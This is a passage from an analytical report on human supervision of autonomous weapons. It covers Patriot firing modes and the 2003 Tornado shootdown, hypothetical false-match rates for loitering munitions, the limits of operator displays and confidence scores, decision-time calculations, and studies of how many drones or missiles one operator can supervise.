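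Crews choose the firing mode separately. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and ranks targets, but the operator has to order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. Crews choose mainly by comparing the time they have with the number of threats. A single aircraft far away leaves time to check its identity and order the shot, while a salvo of low-flying missiles may leave only seconds for each. Friendly aircraft nearby are a reason to stay in semi-automatic mode. According to Deveraux, crews return to semi-automatic mode or shut the system down once the threat has passed.

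Combining "weapons tight" with automatic fire can seem more cautious than it is. The battery may fire only at tracks identified as hostile, but the software makes that identification, so it effectively decides when to fire. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after misidentifying them as missiles, and a stricter weapons control status gives little protection against that kind of error.

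Some limits work by controlling what other people do. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding paper that interprets doctrine, describes the "base defense zone", a block of airspace around an air base that extends as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach. The zone has set procedures for entry, exit and identification, and pilots who follow them are easier to recognise as friendly. But the crew of a damaged aircraft returning off its route with no working radio, who most need this protection, will not be following the procedures.

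A battery can also lose contact with its headquarters. The US Army manual calls this "autonomous" operation, but the word refers to the unit, whose crew may still approve every shot. The crew follows the last rules it received. If headquarters declared "weapons free" when no friendly aircraft were in the area, a crew that has since lost contact may never hear that friendly aircraft are returning. An expiry time on the order reduces this danger, as a time limit does for a loitering munition.

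### How area and time change the odds

The figures below are hypothetical. Suppose a loitering munition searches for tanks in an area with 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and wrongly matches 1% of the civilian vehicles it scans to its target profile. If it scans *n* civilian vehicles with an error rate of *p*, the expected number of false matches is *n* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

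| Search | Civilian vehicles scanned | Error rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km², one pass | 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 2 km², one pass | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2 km², four hours, 20 new vehicles an hour | 120 | 1% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 2 km², one pass, higher error rate | 40 | 5% | 2 | 87% |

Shrinking the area from 10 to 2 square kilometres cuts the expected number of false matches by four-fifths, but one search in three still produces at least one false match. A long search can undo much of the benefit, as the third row shows, because traffic keeps bringing new vehicles into the small area.

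A false match leads to a wrong attack only if the munition acts on it before finding a real target. This happens more often when there are fewer real targets. Suppose the 10 square kilometres contain two tanks, and the munition recognises each with a probability of 90%. On average, it would make 1.8 correct matches and 2 false ones, so more than half of its matches would be false, even though it classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly. If intelligence correctly places both tanks inside the smaller area, the share of false matches falls to about 18%. If the intelligence is wrong and the smaller area contains no tanks, every match is false.

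The percentages in the last column assume that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. In practice, similar vehicles tend to cause similar errors. If the 200 vehicles travel in 20 convoys of ten identical lorries, and the munition matches either a whole convoy or none of it, the expected number of false matches is still 2. The chance of at least one falls to about 18%, but any error covers ten vehicles. Fog or a software fault could likewise affect every vehicle in the area. When errors cluster like this, most searches look safe but the occasional failure is much worse, especially if the commander has launched several munitions together.

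Repeated scanning also violates the table's assumption that each vehicle has only one chance to cause an error. A munition that circles back and scans the same tractor from different angles has several chances to misidentify it. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring several consistent matches before an attack, but the munition will then miss more real targets.

### What limits cannot cover

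After launch, a bus may drive into the search area, or a family there may take shelter beside a parked tank, and none of the weapon's limits will stop the attack. A shorter search makes this less likely, and a commander can sometimes block the roads or give warnings. Physical barriers have a poor record on land, however. Signs and fences around minefields did not protect civilians well enough, and the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

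Surrender is a problem because it can change a target's legal status without changing what the weapon's sensors detect. A tank whose crew has climbed out and raised a white flag may look just like one whose crew is about to fire. Deveraux replies that forces need not use these weapons against soldiers on foot, and he cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's concession that the question seldom arises in some kinds of warfare. This is a good answer for submarines and uncrewed radars, but a weaker one for vehicles whose crews might surrender.

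Decoys work by matching the target profile. An enemy who knows that a munition homes in on a certain radar signal can lure it to a cheap transmitter in an empty field, where it is wasted. If the transmitter is next to a clinic, it also endangers the patients. Narrowing the profile helps to exclude civilian objects, but it does not protect against decoys if the enemy can copy the narrower signal.

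Finally, the real surroundings may differ from those in which engineers tested the weapon. A combine harvester model missing from the tests might look like an armoured vehicle to the sensor, or snow might alter the heat pattern of ordinary cars. As the last row of the table shows, if the true error rate is 5% instead of 1%, the smaller area is as dangerous as the larger one seemed to be. A commander who chose 2 square kilometres based on the test figures could not know this before launch.

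### Retasking in flight

Some weapons can receive new instructions after launch. The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk, for example, can receive a new target by satellite, although it flies to a location and does not search for targets itself. Deveraux imagines loitering munitions whose operators could move them to another area or give them a different mission. This would let a commander act on newer information and limit the search to a smaller area.

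Retasking a weapon to a new area amounts to a second launch decision, often with less time to plan, so someone has to check every setting again. A no-strike map drawn for one valley does not cover a school in the next, and a target profile that was safe to use at the front may match farm machinery behind it. If an interface lets an operator drag a search area across a map in two seconds without prompting for these checks, the operator could easily skip them.

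An operator's order also has to reach the weapon. Delays between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, according to Boulanin and colleagues. If an operator redirects ten munitions and jamming blocks the order to three of them, those three will carry on with the old mission. The operator needs a confirmation from each munition to know which ones received the order. Planners should also decide before launch what a munition does if it receives only part of an order. A link that accepts new targets also has to reject false orders from the enemy.

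### Whether limits can replace a supervisor

Deveraux argues that the debate about autonomous weapons concentrates too much on the last moments of a strike. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. He proposes a framework with four parts:

- certification: the staff who plan for these weapons and the operators who use them receive special training;
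- authority: commanders know who may approve a launch, with higher headquarters deciding on the most controversial weapons and brigades or battalions on others;
- restrictions: staffs set limits for each mission, using the checklist;
- accountability: units report and investigate unintended engagements, and the Pentagon shares the lessons.

Deveraux says policy should treat a certified staff's planning of a lawful attack as the "appropriate" human judgment that the directive requires. This would give commanders a much clearer standard than they have now. But the claim that a human is always in the loop is true of every weapon, even a carelessly scattered mine, so it cannot distinguish good control from bad. The case for doing without a supervisor has to rest on how well the limits work, and the evidence from Deveraux's own examples is mixed.

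Deveraux's first type of mission is attacking critical targets, such as air defence radars, rocket launchers and command posts, deep in enemy territory. Planners would confine the munitions to suspected enemy areas and set times. Radars suit this type of mission because their signals are distinctive. Command posts are harder to identify. Deveraux suggests a profile of tents with heavy electronic emissions, but this could also fit a field hospital or a relief agency's camp. He accepts that many strikes would probably go unobserved, so a unit might use a faulty profile for days before anyone noticed.

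The second type is protection against incoming attacks. Deveraux's strongest argument is that an operator watching a fast missile defence system may have too little time to intervene and may just trust the machine. Choices made beforehand already largely determine what the system does. This shows how weak supervision can be, but it does not show that limits are enough by themselves. His own proposal, a "bubble" of small drones that ram enemy drones, starts with an operator who supervises them on a tablet and can end the mission. Supervision is still the normal arrangement there, and the commander could give it up as an emergency measure if the unit was about to be overrun.

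For terrain denial, his third type, Deveraux describes an "aerial minefield" of loitering munitions over ground that the enemy must cross. Its advantage over buried mines is that operators can switch it off to let civilians through and need not leave explosives behind. But switching it off on demand requires a working link, and Deveraux would let the munitions continue alone if communications were poor. He suggests that a minefield over a supply route could attack any group of three or more vehicles, a profile that an aid convoy would fit. Elsewhere he suggests that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, which would probably rule out this example.

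The opposite view is that planning alone can never be enough. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini call control at the planning stage too permissive, particularly for targets that planners did not know about. By default, they want a person to choose each target. They would allow a supervised system to defend an occupied site or vehicle if the operator can veto its attacks, but they would not accept any weapon that attacks without further human involvement. They also want more control over weapons that loiter, because loitering makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

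Their rule is simple to apply, but it would forbid some uses that pose little risk to civilians, such as a short search for warships in an empty stretch of sea. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, observes that armed forces already leave mines unattended and fire missiles they cannot guide in flight. He treats the question as one of managing risk. The people responsible for an attack need enough information, and enough ability to change what the weapon does, to meet their legal duties. How much they need depends on what could go wrong during the attack.

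Boulanin and colleagues divide control into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and supervision by people who can intervene. They argue that nearly all uses need a combination of the three, because each can fail for different reasons. Jamming can cut off a supervisor, so the weapon also needs tight limits. Those limits become less dependable during a long search, so supervision matters more. In a town, commanders may be unable to keep civilians away, so they need stricter limits and closer supervision. The researchers allow one narrow exception, for a weapon that attacks only objects. It might not need live supervision if its limits and surroundings make the user sufficiently certain that protected people and property are not at risk.

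This exception is a better guide than either general rule because it requires the commander to justify the absence of a supervisor case by case. An aerial minefield could qualify if its munitions attacked only tracked vehicles for half an hour, on ground that the force had cleared of civilians and could still observe. The minefield over the supply route would not qualify, since it would attack any three vehicles on a road that civilians might also use. But commanders will most want to do without supervision deep in enemy territory, where jamming is likely and where they know least about who else is on the road.

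## What the operator can see

A supervisor can make up for gaps in a weapon's limits only by noticing when something has gone wrong, and most operators have to do this from a screen. Information about a target passes through a sensor, processing software, a classifier and often a data link before it reaches that screen. Some of it disappears or arrives late, and the screen shows much of the rest as symbols.

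### From radar echo to symbol

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes one of the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in 2003. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night when a Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew fired, and both airmen died.

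An air defence radar mainly measures where an object is and how it moves. To tell friends from enemies, the battery also sent an identification signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. An operator can't tell from a missing reply alone whether the aircraft is hostile, its transponder is broken or the battery lacks the right codes.

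The software needs several echoes to form a track, so a turn or a dive shows up slightly late. It can also merge two aircraft that fly close together, or create a track where nothing is flying. According to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery in 2003, said that its operators saw apparent incoming ballistic missiles that were sometimes American aircraft and sometimes nothing at all.

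The classifier compares each track with stored criteria. Patriot's included speed, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado jet coming in to land, so the crew saw the symbol for a missile heading straight at them. The symbol looks the same whether a track fits the criteria perfectly or barely. It can also change. British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

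The crew might have corrected the mistake with information from other units, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. The investigators thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

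The display is the last filter on the information that reaches the operator. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, an article on the US Army's review of Patriot, argues that operators need far more than "a simple display of icons on a screen" to understand what is going on.

### From camera to video

Unlike a Patriot crew, the operator of a camera-equipped loitering munition sees an image of the target itself. How much the image shows depends on distance. From a kilometre away, for example, a camera with a 30-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide covers about 540 metres of ground. Each pixel covers about 42 centimetres, so a person is only a pixel or two wide. From 100 metres, each pixel covers about 4 centimetres, and the operator may be able to tell a rifle from a spade. But the picture is only 54 metres across, and a munition diving at 50 metres per second will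 hit in two seconds. A child approaching from the side may already be out of view. A zoom lens shows the same detail from farther away, but it narrows the view in the same way.

The picture is also slightly old when it arrives, because equipment has to compress, send and decode it. With a delay of half a second, the munition in this example is 25 metres closer to the target than it appears. Compression can remove small details, especially when the link is weak. As the signal weakens, analogue video tends to get gradually noisier, while digital video may look fine until it breaks into blocks or freezes. A frozen picture of an empty road can look like a live one unless the display shows the age of the image.

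The operator can lose the picture altogether. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so at 20 kilometres it is a quarter as strong as at 10. As the munition descends, hills, trees, buildings and eventually the curve of the earth can block the signal, often just when the operator most wants to check the target. A relay aircraft flying higher can help the signal clear these obstacles.

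Jamming affects the two directions of the link differently. Video travels from the munition to the operator, so a jammer has to overpower the signal at the operator's receiver. Commands travel the other way, and a jammer near the target is well placed to block them as the munition approaches. The operator may therefore still have clear video from a munition that can no longer receive an abort command. If the whole link breaks, terminal guidance may still complete the attack, but the operator can't see it and may never learn what the munition hit unless another drone is watching.

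### Three levels of situation awareness

Both kinds of operator need situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. Puscas (2022) applies this model to weapons in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The table compares the two displays at each level.

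| Level | Air defence tracks | Munition video |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Good over a wide area, but only for objects that the radar has detected | Good for the target's appearance, but only inside a narrow frame |
| Understanding | Weak if the operator has only the software's label; better with flight plans and reports from other units | Better for visible activity, such as soldiers loading a lorry; poor for who is inside a building |
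| Projecting | Good for where an object will go if it keeps its course; poor for what its pilot intends | Possible for movement near the target, until people leave the frame or the picture fails |

A mistake at one level carries over to the next. The Patriot crew in Kuwait perceived the symbol correctly, but the symbol was wrong, so they misunderstood the situation and projected an attack that was not coming. A display that shows clearly where a track is heading can make such a mistake more convincing.

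Projection is also difficult when a display shows only current values. To tell whether an aircraft is climbing, the operator has to remember its previous altitude. In 1988 crew members on the American cruiser *Vincennes* believed an Iranian airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing, and the ship shot it down. Puscas partly blames an overly complex and inadequate display. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend displaying current data alongside past values and expected future ones. Their advice comes from a review of 120 articles and feedback from designers, not from tests on weapon crews.

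### What UNIDIR found about interfaces

After reviewing research on automation, much of it from outside the military, and interviewing eight specialists, Puscas concludes that an interface gives people control only if it is usable and they are trained to use it. It should let them observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and influence what it does. An interface can do one of these without the others. For example, a map might show the position of every loitering munition in a group but not which vehicle each will attack.

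The study warns against confusing a clear interface with a simple one. The American directive requires readily understandable interfaces, and designers might respond by removing information. Many of the specialists Puscas cites think this only hides a system's complexity from its users. A single green light for "system normal" would be easy to understand, but it might stay green while fog was making the classifier unreliable.

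Good design can still remove work that doesn't help the operator. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers developed interfaces that let them point the camera without steering the aircraft. Puscas also describes proposals for systems that prompt a human for input when they cannot interpret something. This would help with an ambiguous track but would not have helped with the Tornado, which met all the computer's criteria for a missile.

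Puscas is cautious about software that explains its own decisions. Most of these tools make sense mainly to machine-learning experts, and in combat an operator may have no time to study an explanation. Explanations can also lead people to accept an output they should have checked.

### Why a confidence score can mislead

Some proposed displays would show the software's confidence that an object is a legitimate target, for example "87% probability". Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to attack, and how the operator should interpret the other 13%. A classifier trained to recognise tanks cannot measure the probability that a tank is a legitimate target, because it cannot detect a surrender.

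The score may be wrong even as a measure of whether the object is a tank. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. About 60% of predictions made with 60% confidence should be correct (*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, 2025). Engineers can check calibration in tests, but the result may not hold elsewhere. In the hypothetical example below, the software displays "90% tank" for some of the vehicles it scans.

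| Setting | Tanks marked "90% tank" | Civilian lorries marked "90% tank" | Share that are really tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with 1,000 tanks and 1,000 lorries | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Search area with 100 tanks and 1,900 lorries | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Same area in snow, which doubles the errors on lorries | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in the tests. In the search area, the software classifies each type of vehicle as accurately as it did in the tests, but there are far more lorries to mistake for tanks. Snow then makes the lorries harder to classify. The operator sees "90%" in all three cases. Engineers could correct the score for a different mix of vehicles if they knew what it was, but a force is unlikely to know this deep in enemy territory.

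Researchers have measured similar problems in civilian image recognition. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a model trained to read digits from house numbers and postal addresses had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 1.5 percentage points on familiar kinds of image, but 16.2 points on a different set of digits. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) found that a classifier looking for vehicles in pictures gave scores too close to 0% and 100%, which in a weapon would make doubtful targets look certain.

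Better models may reduce the problem. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which larger models, trained on more data, tended to be both more accurate and better calibrated under new conditions. It also cites earlier work in which calibration got worse even though accuracy partly held up, so good accuracy in a new setting doesn't guarantee reliable scores. None of these experiments involved an enemy trying to fool the classifier, and such attempts could make the scores even less reliable.

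### What usually stays hidden

Even with a good display, an operator usually cannot observe several things that matter for deciding whether to intervene:

- Why the weapon chose a target. The screen may show a label and a score but not which features produced them. One common tool, LIME, changes parts of the input and records how the output changes. It might reveal that the software was relying on a vehicle's tracks, for example, but it can be unreliable.
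- What the weapon rejected. If the software rates a track as 55% likely to be a missile and 45% likely to be a friendly jet, the operator may see only the missile symbol. People whom the sensor missed do not appear at all.
- Whether an enemy is deceiving the sensor. A different kind of sensor may expose a decoy, for instance if a radar detects a vehicle but a thermal camera finds no engine heat.
- Whether conditions still resemble the tests. Software can warn that an image looks unlike its training data, but it will miss some changes. Checking whether the scores are still right requires knowing what the targets really were, and deep strikes often go unobserved.

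Operators sometimes lack information that other people have. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Army tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but operator training never covered this. A crew that knew about the fault would have had a reason to doubt the missile symbol, even with the same display.

An operator cannot fairly be held responsible for errors that the equipment hides. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that people can catch errors only if they are detectable. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

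### What better displays have fixed

Showing people more of the software's reasoning helps them use its correct advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed little more than how the software weighted travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed the calculations, so participants could notice if the software had overlooked rain on the route.

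Among students who saw no confidence ratings, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 85% to 91%. They also made correct decisions about a second faster. But they rejected 72% of wrong recommendations with the basic display and only 73% with the fuller one, even though the evidence of an error was on the screen.

About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant the software was right 90% and 60% of the time, which was exactly true. The labels did not improve overall performance. Students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those marked "highly confident". They also accepted more of the correct recommendations marked "highly confident", so the labels helped on some missions and hurt on others. This is discouraging for confidence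 displays, because confidence scores in combat would rarely be so well calibrated.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which students could choose when to see a more detailed display. They asked for it on about 40% of missions, and their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. When the researchers pooled six experiments, they again found that fuller displays helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. Trained crews might check more carefully than students doing a simplified task, but they also work under much greater pressure, so there is little reason to assume they would do better.

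Three-dimensional displays have had mixed results. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised simulated drone fleets of three sizes on a mixed-reality table, which displays a virtual landscape in front of the user. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to test the pilots' awareness. As the fleet grew, the pilots' awareness of the mission's progress showed no consistent trend, while their average mental load rating rose from 4.17 to 6.33. One pilot went back to a flat map when the three-dimensional view was hard to line up.

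Freezing a simulation and questioning people about it tests their awareness better than asking how aware they feel, because someone who has missed a hazard doesn't know it. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual displays with ones that use touch, but relied on its 18 participants' own ratings of their awareness.

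Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has developed a new interface that replaces the old "pixelated shapes" with three-dimensional graphics and has easier status pages. The company says its tests showed faster reactions and less potential for error, but Defence Blog's *Raytheon engineers integrates gamer-style interface into Patriot system* gives no figures. Clearer graphics could help a crew find a track's altitude or notice a change of course, but they would not correct a wrong identification by the computer.

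Some of the most useful changes are to the information that reaches the display. After the Tornado accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its identification system with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of failure in it. Neither measure would alter a Patriot screen, but a pilot who knew that the transponder had failed could have followed the procedures for returning without one, giving air defence crews a better chance of recognising the aircraft.

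## How much time and attention supervision needs

A clear display helps only if operators have time to read it. A fast target may leave them only a few seconds, and they may have to make decisions about several weapons at once. On a quiet watch, they have plenty of time but find it hard to keep paying attention.

### The time left for a decision

When an air defence battery faces an approaching missile, the time available for a human decision is:

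decision time = (detection range − last useful range) ÷ closing speed − processing time

Detection range is the distance at which the radar first picks up the missile. The last useful range is the shortest distance at which firing still helps. An interceptor fired later would be too late to stop the missile, or would hit it so close to the battery that the wreckage did damage. Closing speed is how fast the missile approaches the battery. Processing time is how long the system takes to do its own work, such as forming a track and identifying it.

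In the hypothetical case below, the radar detects the missile at 20 km, the last useful range is 5 km and processing takes 10 seconds.

| Closing speed | Time to cover the 15 km | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 17 seconds | Under 7 seconds |
| 1,500 m/s | 10 seconds | None |

Tripling the speed from 300 to 900 m/s cuts the person's time to a sixth, because processing takes 10 seconds at any speed. Crews have even less time at high speeds than the table shows. An interceptor needs time to reach its target, so a crew has to fire at a faster missile while it is more than 5 km away.

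Detecting the missile at 30 km instead of 20 km would add 33 seconds if it flies at 300 m/s and 11 seconds if it flies at 900 m/s. But the curve of the earth hides low-flying missiles, so a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 km away, however powerful the radar is. Faster processing also helps, but in this example it can add at most 10 seconds.

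The operator has to notice the track, work out what it is, decide and press a control. Forty seconds might be enough to ask by radio whether a friendly aircraft is overdue, but seven seconds allows little more than a reaction to the symbol on the screen. Patriot crews in automatic mode have had about 15 seconds to reject an engagement, according to *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan. If the operator is still undecided when the time runs out, a battery holds fire in semi-automatic mode and shoots in automatic mode.

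The same calculation applies to a camera-equipped munition diving on a target. Suppose its operator can recognise the target from 500 metres and has to send any abort command before the munition is within 100 metres. At 50 metres per second, that leaves eight seconds, minus any delay in the video.

### Too fast or too numerous

Some engagements are too fast for a person to supervise, even one at a time. If a missile leaves four seconds for a decision, more operators would not help, because each would have the same four seconds. The commander can gain time only by detecting the missile earlier or speeding up the processing. The alternative is to make the decision beforehand by choosing the firing mode and the target criteria.

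Other engagements are each slow enough for a person to supervise, but too many happen at once for one person to supervise them all. An operator might have a minute to check one loitering munition's target, but not if twenty munitions find targets in that same minute. In these cases, adding operators helps, as does launching the munitions in smaller groups. But both remedies give up some of the benefit of cheap drones, which armed forces often buy in large numbers partly to avoid needing a crew for each.

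A missile salvo can present both problems. If eight missiles approach together at 300 m/s in the example above, one operator has 40 seconds for all of them, or five seconds each. Four operators who split the missiles evenly, with no overlap, would have 20 seconds for each. At 900 m/s, four operators would have about three seconds for each missile, and eight would have less than seven.

### Fan-out

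Researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise "fan-out". The basic formula comes from work on ground robots, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to drones:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance, including the time to understand the problem, solve it and send the instruction. If a drone can work unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others before the first needs help again. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 7.

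This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice a drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. With 20 seconds of waiting, each drone takes up 40 seconds instead of 20, and the fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4.

One experiment tested the effect of waiting on 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or in officer training. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions, one busier than the other. Three people used each of the four versions of the planning software. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

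In the busier session, counting the waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software, with the smallest drop in the most automated version. Most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, happened because the operator hadn't realised that a drone needed attention. Queues accounted for far less. One version of the software showed upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. With only three people on each version, the percentages are rough, but they suggest that an operator's capacity depends heavily on how quickly they notice problems.

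### What the formula leaves out

Cummings and Mitchell describe fan-out as an upper limit, not a prediction. In the example, an operator with seven drones would be busy every second, because seven 20-second interactions fill the 140-second cycle. Earlier studies found that people perform much worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. An operator with five drones would already be slightly above that level.

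The formula also uses averages, so it doesn't account for several machines needing attention at once. Suppose each of *n* munitions selects one target at a random moment during a search lasting *T* seconds, and the operator needs *d* seconds to check each target. The chance that at least two selections come within *d* seconds of each other is 1 − (1 − (*n* − 1)*d*/*T*)ⁿ. With ten munitions, a ten-minute search and 20-second checks, the operator is busy only a third of the time, but the chance of an overlap is 97%. With four munitions it is still 34%. If a munition can circle until the operator is free, an overlap does no harm unless the target drives away in the meantime. A munition that attacks by default will go ahead even if the operator is still checking another target.

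Cummings and Mitchell assume that the machines are identical and work independently. Real weapons may depend on each other, for example if one munition is meant to destroy a radar before the others arrive. The formula also leaves out how serious a mistake would be, how long the operator has been on duty, and the effort of recalling what one weapon was doing after dealing with another. Cummings and Mitchell think this effort matters, but they could not measure it separately.

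Neglect time is the hardest quantity to define for an autonomous weapon. When a robot gets stuck, its lack of progress shows that it needs help. But a munition diving on a school bus that it has classified as an armoured vehicle shows no drop in performance, so nothing indicates when it needs its operator. Planners might instead use the time the munition can fly unaided as its neglect time. If that is 20 minutes and each interaction takes 20 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of 61, but that figure does not show whether one person could catch a bad attack by any of the 61 munitions.

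### Supervising several Tomahawks

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain ran one of the best-known experiments on supervising several weapons, using a simulator for the version of the Tomahawk missile that can receive a new target in flight. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes how 42 US Navy personnel watched the missiles on a map and redirected them when orders or circumstances changed. A second screen showed which missiles could reach which targets, along with text messages from superiors and status reports from the missiles.

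The participants handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with new targets appearing every two or four minutes. Cummings and colleagues report that performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both rates. They add that air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The missiles flew themselves, so the limit came from planning and monitoring alone.

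Two results weaken the evidence for a limit somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles. Cummings's 2004 paper measured situation awareness by sending participants questions, such as how many missiles would have hit by a certain time, and found no significant difference between levels of workload. She suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) then tested 42 university students with the same three numbers of missiles and could not confirm the earlier estimates. This may be because students differ from sailors, but a limit that depends on who is tested is of little use as a general rule.

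The researchers had repeatedly told participants to answer text messages only when nothing else was happening. To their surprise, many kept answering while a missile urgently needed a new target. Participants who did so tended to have lower overall scores, though the correlation was modest (about −0.29) and the analysis was not planned in advance. The finding still matters for real supervisors, who also have to answer superiors while they watch their weapons.

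### From a handful of drones to a swarm

Other studies give very different numbers, largely because their tasks differed. The first three rows below come from a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. The other two are from *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, which tested experienced military operators, and *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, which measured how hard people worked as their fleet grew.

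| Machines | Number per person | The person's task |
|---|---|---|
| Combat drones attacking air defences | About 5 | Replan missions and manage attacks |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Up to 8 | Set overall goals |
| Tomahawk missiles | Up to 12 | Redirect missiles in flight |
| Military drones | Up to 15 | Monitor the health of the aircraft |
| Drones on a surveillance task | 3 manageable, more than 6 difficult | Check health, analyse sensor data and assign drones |

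The figure of eight, for search munitions, comes from the case most like supervising an autonomous weapon, but it was based on the assumption that the munitions could detect targets and divide up the work without human help. The review notes that munitions in service did not yet have these abilities. Setting goals for eight munitions is also much less work than checking what each one is about to hit.

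The surveillance experiment helps explain why the work can grow faster than the number of drones. Each extra drone needs monitoring and can also get in the way of every other drone. Going from three drones to six raises the number of pairs that might conflict from three to 15. The researchers reduced this burden by grouping the drones into teams, so participants could direct a team instead of each aircraft.

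Requiring approval for every attack limits the number of weapons an operator can supervise more than allowing a veto does, because approval takes up the operator's time even when nothing is wrong. This fits Cummings and Mitchell's result, in which the version with a 30-second veto lost the least capacity. But the 2007 review also describes experiments with up to four drones in which people performed better, and were more aware of the situation, when they had to approve the software's plans. Both findings can hold if approval keeps people engaged when there are few decisions and overwhelms them when there are many. A commander who switches from approval to veto in order to launch more weapons may therefore make the operator less aware of the situation.

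DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried far larger numbers of robots in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET). It aimed to have teams of up to 250 air and ground robots operate in towns, and held its field exercises at urban training sites. One team planned to bring at least 250 vehicles to the final exercise but had only 183, of which 139 flew, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

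Numbers like these are possible because the operator gives orders to groups. An operator might, for example, tell forty drones to surround a building and leave the software to choose their routes. Julie Adams and two colleagues measured the workload of one team's commander at the final exercise. It often crossed their threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm. But the commander did not have to judge a hundred separate targets, so the exercise is weak evidence that one person could veto the attacks of a hundred armed drones.

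A related DARPA programme, CODE, had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft. *GURU* (2026) reports that some trials took place with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. Without communications, the aircraft can continue their mission but the commander cannot supervise them, so the ratio of one person to several aircraft describes supervision only while the link works.

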